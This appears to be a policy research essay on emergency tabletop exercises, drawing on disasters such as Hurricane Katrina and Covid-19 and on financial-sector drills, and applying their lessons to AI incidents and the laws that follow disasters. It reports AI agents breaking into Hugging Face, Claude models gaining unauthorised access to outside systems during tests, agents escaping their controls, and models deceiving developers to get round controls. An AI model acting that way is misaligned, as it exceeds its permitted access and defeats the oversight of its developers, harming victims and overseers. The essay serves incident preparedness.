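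The evidence that the tabletop exercise, Elsa, helped is weaker. Five of the 13 respondents who had attended Elsa said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates. Elsa was mainly for commanders, but most respondents had done hands-on work that night, so the results may understate Elsa's value. It probably also helped introduce the plan that staff practised a week later.

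Greater Manchester Police had found a serious fault a year before the bombing. In May 2016, during Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack at a shopping centre overwhelmed the force duty officer, who takes charge of the early police response. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* reports that the chairman of the public inquiry into the bombing called this a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for a similar attack. An official inspector had also warned an assistant chief constable about the problem that year.

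Greater Manchester Police knew by 2017 that its duty officer could be overburdened but did not take adequate steps to prevent it, according to the inquiry's findings as listed in Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises 'unreservedly' for 'inadequate' response to Manchester Arena bombing*. The duty officer was overburdened again on the night of the attack. The force has since admitted that it failed to act on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the load. One of these exercises, Winchester Accord, had safely exposed the problem a year before the attack, which left time to share out the duty officer's tasks.

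### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

New Orleans had an unusually accurate rehearsal for Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004, 13 months before Katrina, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days planning for a fictional hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the city flooded, hospital generators failed and 200,000 to 300,000 people needed evacuating after the storm hit. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes what happened to the planning work afterwards.

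Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but the Louisiana officials had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to draft the plan. By FEMA's definitions, much of Pam was therefore a workshop. FEMA had also found their first proposal too expensive, so they dropped six subjects, including evacuation before the storm. That choice was defensible with limited money because, as officials later explained, state plans and other studies already covered early evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the days after landfall.

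The delays that followed are harder to defend. A contractor produced a 120-page draft plan within two weeks, but FEMA postponed the next session, in September 2004, because it could not find $15,000 for travel. That was about 1% of the more than $1.5 million FEMA had committed to the project by the time Katrina hit. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered covering the shortfall itself.

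As a result, the workshop on transport took place only in late July 2005. Participants judged that they had done less than 10% of the planning for buses and passengers. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, although one FEMA official thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. The head of emergency preparedness in New Orleans said the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses. FEMA received the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

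Other parts of the draft did help. Rescue crews used a method from the Pam workshops, taking people to high ground, where others were supposed to pick them up and take them to temporary medical centres. The crews saved thousands of people this way, but there was often no transport to the centres, and many of those rescued spent days on dry ground without food or water. The planners had also foreseen that floodwater would trap hospital patients, but they hadn't worked out how to move them.

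Madhu Beriwal, whose company had drafted the plan, told the Senate that the Hurricane Pam exercise had saved lives. She had an interest in saying so, but the committee agreed that the exercise had improved the response. Its report, *Hurricane Katrina*, also found that officials had ignored many of the lessons or applied them badly. Both judgements are fair, because rescuers had a workable method from the exercise but lacked the vehicles to complete it.

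### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Its final report found that the country's preparations were "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ. The public inquiry into Covid-19 heard that the lessons were kept secret from local government. The findings were relevant to council workers, who were later among those who delivered food to vulnerable people and helped to vaccinate them.

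Despite Cygnus, many people in Britain and abroad believed in 2019 that the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett (2024), the inquiry's chair, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She also found that governments had not learned enough from past exercises and outbreaks.

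The planners had recognised how many people a pandemic might kill. In 2019, the government's worst case for influenza was 820,000 deaths. But its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza. People without symptoms could spread Covid-19, so officials had to test for infections and trace contacts. Hallett found that planners had neglected a system for testing and tracing that could expand quickly, and that officials virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy once the pandemic began.

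Britain might have eased the strain on hospitals and councils by acting on everything it learned from Cygnus. It probably still would have lacked a mass testing system, because the scenario concerned a different disease. A more severe scenario does not make up for a wrong assumption about how the harm spreads.

Some of the missing preparations would have been cheap. Researchers design a "hibernated" study in advance and start it as soon as an outbreak begins. From 2009 to January 2020, the health department's research institute committed only about £3.8 million to nine such studies for pandemics, though it now spends more than £1 billion a year on research. When Covid-19 came, the Office for National Statistics had to build its national infection survey from scratch.

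The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) still recommended a pandemic exercise for the whole country at least every three years. That is a sensible minimum, but another exercise will achieve little if its findings go unimplemented, as many of those from Cygnus did.

### South Korea's laboratory exercise

South Korea's disease control agency used a scenario much closer to what happened, and acted on it at once. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen specialists discussed a hypothetical family who had caught pneumonia on a trip to China, according to a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2020). China announced the outbreak in Wuhan two weeks later.

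*Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, describes how the tabletop exercise led the agency to realize it needed a test for coronaviruses in general, including those that normally infect animals. The laboratory had added such a test to its procedure by 7 January, when the first suspected patient appeared. China did not release the new virus's genome until 12 January. The South Korean test detected the country's first case on 19 January, and the laboratory confirmed it the next day by comparing the result with that genome. By 24 January, all 18 regional public laboratories were using the test.

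The tabletop probably saved days rather than months. Scientists had published general methods for detecting coronaviruses years before, and the World Health Organization's website carried a test for the new virus by 13 January. Kim and colleagues were also describing their own agency's success. But an early start matters in a fast-growing epidemic, and this is about the clearest recorded example of a tabletop helping a real response.

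The agency owed some of its success to South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus and gave its planners good reason to choose a coronavirus for the scenario. They had also prepared more broadly than the scenario suggests. In 2018, they set up a procedure for identifying an unknown disease from its symptoms, which for respiratory illness began with tests for 31 known germs. Most of this work would still have been useful if the pneumonia in Wuhan had come from something other than a coronavirus.

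### Which faults get repaired

The South Korean specialists and the Manchester hospital staff could themselves fix many of the problems they found. The laboratory could develop a test, and a hospital could change how it supplied blood. But hiring bus drivers in New Orleans and building a national testing system in Britain required money and decisions from people who mostly hadn't taken part in the exercises. Greater Manchester Police is an exception, because its own managers could have reduced the duty officer's workload.

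Tabletops are cheap partly because they postpone the expense of fixing problems they reveal. Players can settle confusion over who is in charge during the exercise, but if they discover that the city has no drivers, somebody still has to find, pay and train them. An organisation would do well to invite whoever controls the budget, or at least to make that person responsible for the corrective action.

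Other fields have the same problem. *Crisis Exercises Are you wasting your time and money*, a paper for an oil-spill conference, argues that organisations identify lessons from incidents without learning them, which suggests that many exercises fail at one of their main purposes. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* treats tabletops as effective only if governments carry out the recommendations. Skryabina and colleagues point out that health exercises and real emergencies keep revealing the same faults, a sign that organisations often do not fix them.

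Famous disasters probably make exercises look less useful than they are. Inquiries follow failures and search for missed warnings, while an organisation that fixes a fault revealed by an exercise and then handles an emergency well seldom gets an inquiry. Nobody knows how many emergencies have gone well because an exercise led someone to fix a problem, such as an incorrect phone list.

The confidence that exercises reliably produce can also be dangerous. A manager who feels ready has less reason to press for more staff, even if the faults in the plan remain. Cygnus is not a clear example, because the officials who reviewed it said plainly that preparations were inadequate. The belief that Britain was well prepared persisted despite their report, and it would have been stronger if the exercise had gone well.

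### What carries over to AI incidents

AI companies can expect much the same benefits from tabletop exercises, which show cheaply who has authority, whom to call and which parts of the plan nobody understands. They also run the same risk of leaving the expensive problems unfixed. Three differences make the other lessons from disaster exercises harder to apply to AI companies.

One difference is speed. FEMA had at least two days' warning that Katrina might hit New Orleans, and its staff spent some of that time copying the Pam plan and reading it through the night. An AI developer may have no warning before an agent starts attacking other computers, so night staff need permission to act and working access to the controls before anything happens. Some AI incidents will unfold slowly enough to allow discussion. OpenAI's incident in July 2026, for example, took days to identify. But a plan that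 depends on having that time is risky.

Planners at AI companies also have less experience to draw on. Pam was based on decades of research on hurricanes, and the South Korean agency had dealt with MERS. The AI incidents of 2026 provide some real cases, but too few to show which kind of disaster is likely. Covid-19 is a good reason to vary the scenarios, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. The South Korean procedure is a better model than the British influenza strategy because its first step was to find out what the disease was. An AI company could likewise leave its players to work out whether a person or a model is behind an attack, as in the invented exercise that began on payday.

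Attackers, unlike hurricanes, can adapt to a response plan. An attacker who learns that a developer will block suspicious accounts can open new ones in advance, and a capable AI agent might do something similar. Rehearsing a response to one method of attack may therefore lose its value quickly. Practice in dealing with the damage should stay useful for longer, because a hospital without power needs generator fuel whoever cut the supply. In Manchester, the casualty plan worked although the attack differed from the one in the exercise, because injured people needed surgeons either way.

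AI companies will also have to repeat their exercises more often. Staff in Manchester said it mattered that they had practised only two months earlier, and one wondered whether the exercise would still have helped after six months. In that time an AI developer may have replaced its main model and some of the controls its staff had practised using, so an interval of three years would be far too long.

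Some of the most important actions are much easier to practise at a software company than in a city. An AI developer can shut down a test copy of its service one night and repeat the drill the following month, whereas New Orleans could not evacuate its residents every few months to check that the buses would arrive.

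## Do the exercises prepare companies, banks, utilities and governments to act together?

An AI developer can practise shutting down its own model, but not a bank's recovery or a power station's restart. If an AI-enabled attack stopped payments or cut off electricity, developers, banks, utilities and governments would need to act together within hours, and each would have information the others lacked. Banks, power companies and financial authorities already hold large exercises, but no AI developer is known to have joined them. CISA's two sessions in 2024 are still the only documented exercises in which AI companies practised with government officials or infrastructure operators.

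### The G7's financial exercises

In April 2024, financial authorities from the G7 countries rehearsed their response to a cyberattack on financial firms and market infrastructure (the systems that process payments and trades) in all seven countries at once. According to the Banque de France, 23 authorities took part, including finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It also mentioned private participants but did not name them. The main aim was to help the authorities coordinate their responses and communicate with one another. The private participants could have included an AI company, but banks and market operators are much more likely because the scenario concerned them directly.

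The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the financial sector, held another exercise on 18 May 2026, again simulating a large attack across every G7 country. The U.S. Treasury (2026) listed only public bodies as participants: finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities. Either private firms no longer took part or the organisers left them off the list. The published outline of the scenario does not mention AI, although US officials had warned the heads of the biggest American banks about a new AI model the month before.

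The G7 Cyber Expert Group announced in *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) that the sessions had tested improvements suggested by previous simulations and workshops, and that it had adopted a long-term plan to hold exercises more often. But it did not say which improvements it had tested or whether they had worked.

In June 2026, the G7 leaders said that the risks of frontier AI required financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate (MLex, *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*, 2026). Their finance ministers met in Bangkok in October, and Japan's minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced afterwards that they had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced models. The exercises will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how financial authorities can respond (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker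 ökar*, 2026). A Japanese official said the authorities would use the results to revise their crisis handbooks. Private financial institutions may join, depending on the scenario.

In the official communiqué, France, which held the G7 presidency, said only that the ministers had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk and how to strengthen their collective preparedness. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* called this a partial confirmation of the drills. Officials had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

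None of these accounts mentions inviting AI developers, and leaving them out would be a mistake. Suppose the exercise begins with AI agents draining accounts at several banks. The central banks will want to know whether anyone can switch the agents off. The developer is best placed to answer that, and to say how quickly it could cut off one of its customers and what else would stop working. Without a developer, the facilitator has to invent the answers, and the players may leave wrongly believing that the agents can be switched off.

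Organisers have some reasons to keep companies out. Officials may want to discuss which bank they would rescue first, or to admit that their own systems are weak, and they will be less frank in front of a company that sells to those banks. The organisers could avoid this problem by having developers join for only part of the session. The United States is due to take over the G7 presidency next, so the US Treasury may have a large say in who is invited.

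### What banks and power companies rehearse

SIFMA, an American trade association for banks, brokers and asset managers, has run a financial industry exercise called Quantum Dawn every two years since 2011. The eighth edition, in November 2025, drew nearly 1,000 participants from more than 100 public and private institutions around the world, according to Mondo Visione's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII Exercise Tests Readiness For Polycrisis Incidents* (2026). The scenario combined a Category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage in market infrastructure and a cyberattack, attributed to a foreign state, that used a previously unknown software flaw.

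SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* describes the cable cut as the most challenging part. Planners who had thought only about hackers would not have found that out. The finding is also a useful warning for AI developers, whose staff may assume they can always reach their own servers and the people who depend on them.

Unlike the AI companies, SIFMA publishes its findings. Its *Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report* (2026) identifies three areas that need more work. Essential staff need credentials that let them into the places they must reach in an emergency. More firms need an agreed procedure for disconnecting from a compromised company and reconnecting later. Firms also need to apply the same standard of evidence when they reconnect to critical suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers.

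An AI developer could easily be one of those suppliers. A bank may use the developer's model directly, or it may buy software that uses the model without knowing who developed the model. During an attack, the bank would have to decide whether to disconnect. Afterwards, it would need evidence that the model was safe to use again, much of which would have to come from the developer. SIFMA also found limited testing across firms and noted that AI was increasingly important, both as a tool for defenders and as an "accelerant".

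SIFMA lists banks, asset managers, market utilities, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and other regulators as past participants in its *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises*, but no AI developers. A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft may have attended as a supplier, but its staff would probably have discussed servers and networks rather than how to contain an AI agent that its operators cannot stop.

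The power industry's counterpart is GridEx, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs every two years, most recently in November 2025. Utilities respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid, while senior executives and government officials hold a separate tabletop. Many of the people who would restore electricity after a real attack therefore get to practice. There is no confirmation that an AI developer took part.

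| Exercise | Scenario | Participants | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, April 2024 | Cyberattack on the financial system in all G7 countries | 23 financial authorities and unnamed private participants | None named |
| Quantum Dawn VIII, November 2025 | Hurricane, cable cut, market outage and cyberattack | Financial firms, regulators, central banks and others | None in SIFMA's description of past participants |
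| GridEx, November 2025 | Cyber and physical attacks on the power grid | Utilities and government agencies | None confirmed |
| G7, 18 May 2026 | Cyberattack across all G7 countries | Financial authorities | None named |
| G7 drills on frontier AI, no date announced | AI-driven cyberattacks | Financial authorities, and perhaps private financial institutions | None announced |

The absence of AI developers does little harm during much of the recovery. A bank restores its records from backups the same way whether a person or an AI agent corrupted them, and a utility's repair crews do not need to know which model the attacker used. Developers matter most in the first hours, when somebody has to identify the model, stop it if possible, and tell the defenders what it is likely to do next.

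### Banks and AI companies plan for different problems

America's largest banks are also planning privately for the "day after" an AI catastrophe. Mills reports that they are working out how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating through a large attack. Some of this is routine because critical industries have to plan for disasters, but AI developers have no comparable duty to rehearse them.

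Mills says AI companies anticipate a political backlash, while banks are preparing for disruption to their operations. During an attack, a bank would want to reach an engineer at the AI developer who could identify and block the attacker's accounts. If the developer's executives had prepared mainly for Congress, they might have a public statement ready before they knew who could take the bank's call. This may be unfair to the developers, whose security teams presumably have their own plans. But executives decide whether to withdraw a profitable model, and Curi describes their planning as political.

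The federal government would have to bring the two industries together, and Mills found it unclear how much the government has planned for a crisis involving both. It would also have to settle disputes between them, such as the one over AI agents' access to customers' bank accounts. Some banks, including JPMorgan, have taken steps to block the agents, although the banks say they have seen no rogue agents and no hack affecting customers' money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that banks should support agents whose access users can grant, limit and revoke. He called it irresponsible to confuse agents acting for their users with cyberattacks.

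Both positions are reasonable on an ordinary day. During an attack, a bank might block every agent within minutes, including those paying customers' rent, and the developers would protest that most of the agents were harmless. A joint exercise could establish in advance which agents a bank would block and how developers could help it tell harmful agents from harmless ones.

Regulators have been checking whether banks' own plans would work. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, and that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing for better recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months, close to what AI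 industry insiders forecast to Curi. Bankers and AI insiders may be hearing these warnings from each other, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

The evidence that some plans are weak is firmer. Colliander reports that in May 2026 Sweden's financial regulator examined 50 banks, insurers and other firms and found, among other faults, shortcomings in their plans for continuity, crises and recovery. In September the regulator began a closer review with visits to firms. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said banks could no longer assume that their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks.

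Suppliers are another weak point. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation for the G20. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, called on banks to make sure that they can respond to and recover from incidents well, and that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026). He also asked authorities to support the safe release of frontier models. A shared exercise would be a natural way to work on both requests, since a bank's resilience may depend on what an AI developer does in the first hour of an incident.

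### The Federal Reserve's wait for Mythos

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury summoned the heads of the top US banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that excels at finding weaknesses in software. The Fed itself had no access to the model for at least the next three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report.

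Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations, including JPMorgan, through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. In June it added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries. On 15 July, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other advanced models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. The report does not establish who decided, or whether the Fed has since got the model.

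Some of the banks the Fed supervises could test their systems against Mythos, but the Fed could not. It could still look for weaknesses with other tools and take part in a tabletop without Mythos, but in the exercise it would have had to rely on the banks or Anthropic to describe what the model could do. Officials in RAND's European exercises had much the same difficulty with an invented model.

Japan moved faster. Okasaka's *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports that in May the country announced a working group of 36 organisations, including large banks, internet banks and the Bank of Japan, to discuss the threat from Mythos. The technology industry also took part in the discussion. On 2 June, Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some of the country's financial institutions were joining Project Glasswing, which she said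 Japan had agreed with the US Treasury some time before (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). The Treasury had therefore agreed to Japan's participation while the American central bank was still waiting.

The working group puts bankers, technology companies and officials in regular contact before an emergency, but it is not an exercise, and a discussion among 36 organisations may achieve little else. Some of the American government's contacts were also leaving at this time. Chris Fall, who led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal office for testing AI models, resigned in July, three months after the administration had picked him, so a phone list from an exercise in the spring would already have been out of date.

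### What AI developers tell one another

AI developers have an arrangement for warning each other, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. It covers three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security | A jailbreak that gets past the model's safeguards |
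| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | The methods of a group trying to break in |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously |

These categories suit prevention better than emergencies. The Frontier Model Forum defines threats as things people do to models, so an agent attacking a bank fits the definition poorly, although members could treat the attack as evidence of a dangerous capability. Sharing is also voluntary. The Forum spent a year working out the scope of the sharing with members' technical experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

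The agreement covers only the Forum's six members, which leaves out banks, utilities and governments, as well as xAI and the Chinese developers. In 2026, an attack on South Korean banks exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, according to Colliander. The banks knew what the attacker had taken, CrowdStrike had studied the attacker's tools, and Anthropic could check its records for the requests to Claude Code. Of the three, only Anthropic was party to the agreement, so it could warn OpenAI or Google through the Forum but would have needed another way to reach a bank in Seoul.

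The Frontier Model Forum has a mandate to create ways of sharing information with governments and others, and wants to extend its work beyond its members. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* said that it hoped to develop material that would help the wider AI field but was too sensitive to publish, and that it aimed to make its sharing compatible with incident reporting. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help the next person who tries. But a utility needs to know only that an attack is likely and which of its systems to watch, and a developer could pass that on without describing the method.

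The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how well the agreement works. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that details of its implementation and use were unclear, though the agreement was still new then.

Competition law also limits how far companies can act together, and the Forum's director has asked the US government for clearer guidance on it. Sharing a warning about a new jailbreak is unlikely to reduce competition. Agreeing with rivals to withdraw similar models on the same day, or to refuse service to the same customer, is riskier because it can look like collusion even when the purpose is to stop an attack. If the lawyers first discuss this during an emergency, they will probably advise each company to act alone. A government agency that led a joint exercise could find out beforehand which decisions the companies would want legal protection for.

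### The summer of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the two companies responded when neither had all the facts. After Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI took four days to recognise that its agents were involved, and only one more to say so publicly.

CISA's 2024 exercise mainly helped companies and officials learn whom to call. That would have done little in this incident, because OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. But OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe, which was the wrong question. A better exercise would have taught OpenAI's staff to check their own agents' activity as soon as a company they dealt with reported a break-in, and to give that company a technical contact while they checked.

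The Forum's agreement was also poorly suited to help, because Hugging Face is not a member. Members could have used the agreement to warn one another once OpenAI knew what had happened, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

OpenAI may not have had a legal duty in California to report the breach. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm to have occurred before a company must report. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The clearest exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies should have to report a loss of developer control at once, even if no one has been harmed.

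Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report around 20 July, when it learned that the agents were its own. The authorities could then have warned other companies a day before the public announcement. But no rule could have made OpenAI report what it had not yet noticed. Gomez and colleagues similarly point out that a reporting trigger is useless if nobody has the data to tell that the event has happened. In this case the evidence was split between Hugging Face, which had evidence of a break-in, and OpenAI, which had evidence of who was behind it.

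A government might also hear about an attack from one industry but not the other. Under the EU's rules for financial firms, the criteria for reporting an incident include whether it affects 100,000 clients or more than 10% of users, or lasts more than 24 hours. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that stopped payments at one bank for two days could meet the EU criteria but fall well short of California's threshold. The bank would then report the attack to its regulator, while the developer of the AI model the attacker used might not have to report it to anyone.

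Anthropic's Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, but the company's response is harder to judge. That would require knowing when its staff noticed the access, when they told the systems' owners, and when the owners noticed for themselves, if they did. Exercise planners should record all three times. A developer that finds such an intrusion while reviewing old tests has no live attack to stop, so it may be tempted to finish its review before telling the victims. The victims would still want to know that day, since they may have to change passwords or check their customers' data.

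After the attack, OpenAI published a technical report on it, which gives exercise planners a real case to work from. By early August, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may keep attackers from learning about the measures, but banks and power companies cannot plan around them if they do not know what the developers have agreed to do.

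### Microsoft's proposals

In December 2026, Microsoft called for governments to prepare with industry for severe AI incidents. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) cites "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" as evidence that once-hypothetical risks are now real. It recommends that governments set up secure channels for sharing information, protocols for public and private responders, plans for continuity and recovery, exercises for severe incidents, and after-action plans so that others can learn from each one.

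Microsoft, like the Frontier Model Forum, would keep reporting, response and information sharing separate. Companies would have some protection when they shared information about weaknesses, near-misses and warning signs. This could help with the problem at Hugging Face, because a company could pass on a suspicion without first having to decide that it had caused a reportable incident.

Microsoft proposes that countries agree on how to classify incidents and what information to exchange, name national points of contact, and hold joint exercises. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also among the clearest gaps. The assessment used public information, so it would have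 missed any secret exercises, but a government is not much better prepared to work with its country's banks if it keeps its plans secret from them.

The G7 could put Microsoft's idea into practice quickly by adding AI developers and a few utilities to the drills its finance ministers have approved. Those exercises would still leave out China, whose developers make some of the most widely used open-weight models. RAND's players wanted a channel to China for this reason. Compatible incident forms and a named contact in each government would be a modest start, and easier for countries that distrust each other to agree to than a shared exercise.

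Points of contact would help only after a company knew that its model was involved. Microsoft also proposes a measure that deals more directly with the delay in July: every AI agent would have its own identity and an accountable owner, and records of its important actions would be kept outside the model. Attackers who run open-weight models could ignore such a scheme, and an agent that had escaped its controls might also remove its label. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a large company that could have labelled them. If the labels had stayed in place, Hugging Face could have told OpenAI on 17 July whose agents they were.

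## Can the exercises shape the laws passed after a disaster?

After a disaster, Congress seldom has time to design a law from scratch, so it often passes a version of an earlier proposal. Executives who decide now what they would ask for in the week after an attack could have a proposal ready when legislators want one. Curi found that the AI companies' planning concentrates on Congress. But the companies' critics have proposals too, and an industry can lose much of its influence over the law that follows a disaster.

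### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard explanation of why officials suddenly take up some subjects after ignoring them for years in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport.

Kingdon argued that a new law needs a problem, a proposal and political will, and that each develops largely on its own. Officials can come to see a condition as a problem because of statistics, complaints or a disaster. Meanwhile, specialists in universities, agencies, congressional offices and lobby groups keep drafting and revising proposals, most of which are abandoned. Those that remain tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. Political will depends on elections, the public mood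 and organised pressure. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, and somebody has to attach a proposal to the problem before the window closes.

Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They often start with a proposal and wait for a problem it can plausibly solve. A company that has wanted a single national AI law for years could present it as the answer to a bank hack, a blackout or an escaped agent.

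Policy windows close quickly because legislators feel they have dealt with the matter, give up, or turn to something else. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that once attention has moved to a problem, it is too late to start work on a new solution. Cairney also complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's theory superficially. Since it is easy to describe almost any law afterwards as a meeting of problem, proposal and politics, a better test is to find out who had written what before the disaster and how much of it Congress enacted.

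### The contest over blame

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon's framework is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. An AI-enabled attack on banks would be such a situation, because people could blame careless developers, weak bank security, a hostile state or a Congress that failed to act, and each explanation would lead to a different law.

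Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied such disputes in *Crisis exploitation* (2009). They define crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of crisis language to change how much support politicians and policies have. After a shock, some people play it down as an unfortunate accident, some treat it as a threat to arrangements worth defending, and some see it as proof that those arrangements have failed. People also argue over the cause. Blaming an outside force protects those in charge, while blaming bad decisions or neglect puts their jobs and policies at risk.

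Boin and colleagues suggest, based on 15 cases, that leaders fare worse when they have been in office a long time, and better when the press already trusts them and when experts rather than politicians run the inquiry. With so few cases, these are more hypotheses than established findings.

An early explanation can also backfire. When bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed more than 190 people in March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. The evidence soon pointed to Islamist terrorists, and voters removed the government three days after the attack. An AI developer could make the same mistake by blaming a hacker for an incident and discovering days later that the agents involved were its own.

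### Oil law after the Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been arguing over liability for oil spills since the 1970s. Walter Jones, who chaired the House committee responsible for shipping, had introduced the latest bill eight days before the accident. The bill became the Oil Pollution Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in August 1990 after both chambers approved the final text unanimously.

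Several parts of the Act drew on proposals made years before the spill. In 1986, Congress had created a fund to pay for clean-ups but had not authorised anyone to collect or spend the money. The Act authorised both. In the 1970s, American negotiators had urged other countries to require double bottoms on tankers. The Act went further by requiring double hulls, with the last single-hulled tankers due to leave American waters by 2015. Kingdon's theory fits this well, since the proposals already existed and the spill made them urgent.

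But the spill also changed which proposals succeeded. One of the things oil and shipping companies wanted most was a federal law that would override state liability rules, and earlier House bills would have given them one. George Mitchell of Maine, who became the Senate's majority leader in 1989, had long opposed this. After the spill his side prevailed, and states remained free to impose unlimited liability, even though the industry had had years to prepare its case.

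The Act also required tanker owners to plan for a worst-case spill and to include unannounced drills in their plans. Frontier developers have no such duty under American law.

### Financial law after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis led to two major laws, one of which Congress passed within weeks. In April 2008, two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote "Break the Glass", a contingency plan for a banking collapse. Its main option was for the government to buy $500 billion of troubled mortgage assets. Swagel later described the planning in *The Financial Crisis: An Inside View* (2009).

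Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to do much the same thing. The House rejected the first version, but Congress passed an amended bill 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Legislators added oversight and limits on executives' pay. They also kept the wording broad enough for the Treasury to put money directly into banks, which the April plan had listed as an alternative.

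"Break the Glass" is probably the closest precedent for what the AI executives are doing. A few people planned in private for a disaster that might never come, and their work shaped an emergency law. Unlike the AI executives, Kashkari and Swagel worked for the government, although the Treasury secretary they served had run Goldman Sachs.

The larger reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, took until July 2010, which gave many more people time to influence it.

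| Part of the Dodd-Frank Act | What existed before the crisis | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a safety commission for financial products in 2007 | A bureau with a single director, housed in the Federal Reserve and with no power over most car dealers |
| Derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset or rate) | Brooksley Born's agency asked in 1998 whether they needed stricter rules, and Congress exempted most of them in 2000 | Many had to go through central clearing houses, with an exception for businesses covering their own commercial risks |
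| Failing financial firms | Regulators could already take over and wind up insured banks | Similar powers over other large financial firms |

Large banks had opposed much of this. They could not prevent the law, but industries won exemptions, and Congress left hundreds of detailed rules for regulators to write later, when most of the public had stopped paying attention. An AI company with good plans might likewise have the most influence in the first few weeks, when hardly anyone else has a draft, and again when regulators write the detailed rules. It would probably have the least influence in between, while the public argues about blame.

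These two cases make the theory look stronger than it is, because both ended in legislation. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a Senate proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 of the 60 votes it needed. There was a problem and a proposal, but not enough political support.

### Congress after the midterms

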